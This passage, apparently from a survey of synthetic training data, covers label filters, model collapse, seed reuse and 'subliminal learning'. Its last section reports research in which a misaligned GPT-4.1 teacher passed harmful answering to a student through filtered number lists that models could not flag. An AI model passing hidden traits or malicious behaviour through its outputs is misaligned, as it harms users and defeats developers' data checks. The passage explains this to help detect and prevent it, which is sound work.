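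Filters that check labels are better supported, at least for one round. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes a classification result that depends on how often a filter accepts correct labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose there are two classes, 40% of the labels are correct, and a filter accepts 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 examples, it keeps 36 with correct labels and 24 with wrong ones. If the errors are random, a classifier with enough data can now learn the correct rule, because most labels for any kind of example are correct. If the errors all affect one kind of example, the classifier may still learn the wrong rule for that kind.

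Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied filtering over many rounds of training. In their theory, a model estimates the weights of a linear formula, and a filter accepts a generated example only if it roughly agrees with the filter's version of the formula. The model's estimate moves towards the filter's version in every round, and reaches it if the amount of accepted data keeps growing.

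Suppose the true value of a weight is 10, the filter's value is 11, the model starts at 8, and each round halves the distance to the filter's value. The model's estimates are then 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. The error drops from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter filter moves the model faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Early improvement is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds to run, and developers need a test set chosen without the filter. The language models often used as filters also add their own biases, as Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey.

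Yi and colleagues found early gains in practice too. They trained a small generator on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a second network rated most realistic. Its FID reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the second network had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the filter passed on information from real data. Filters trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains, and some to a decline. In a test on news summaries, the filter also used real data, because it compared each generated summary with one written by a person.

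When Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly trained an ImageNet classifier on its own labels, accuracy fell if they used every example and held steady if they kept hard examples whose labels passed a check. The images were real in every round, so the experiment tested how wrong labels build up, not how generated images lose variety.

Some reported collapse may come simply from reusing a random seed, the number that determines a generator's random choices. *Break Step* (2026) traces a rapid loss of variety to programs that reuse the same seed in every round. In its experiments, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model trained on 2,100 of its own texts for three rounds. Giving each request its own seed prevented the rapid loss without any filter.

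### Subliminal learning

All four heuristics rely on a dataset's problems being visible in the examples themselves. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that they are not always visible there. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

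Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 that gave malicious answers after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with none for the original model. Language models could not reliably find the trait in the data when asked to.

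The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student had the same base model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to a Qwen model, for instance. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher's differ from them by a small change d. Let J be the table that shows how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction

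JᵀJd

The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's parameters and usually moves closer, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with a different base has a different J, so the result no longer holds. The calculation covers a single step on the teacher's exact outputs, but the experiments show the effect can persist over many steps on filtered text.

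Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts often did too. The simplest precaution is to generate the data with a model that has a different base model from the one being trained. Removing the tokens is harder, because finding them requires a comparison with a second teacher that lacks the trait, and a developer who doesn't suspect a trait has no reason to make that comparison.
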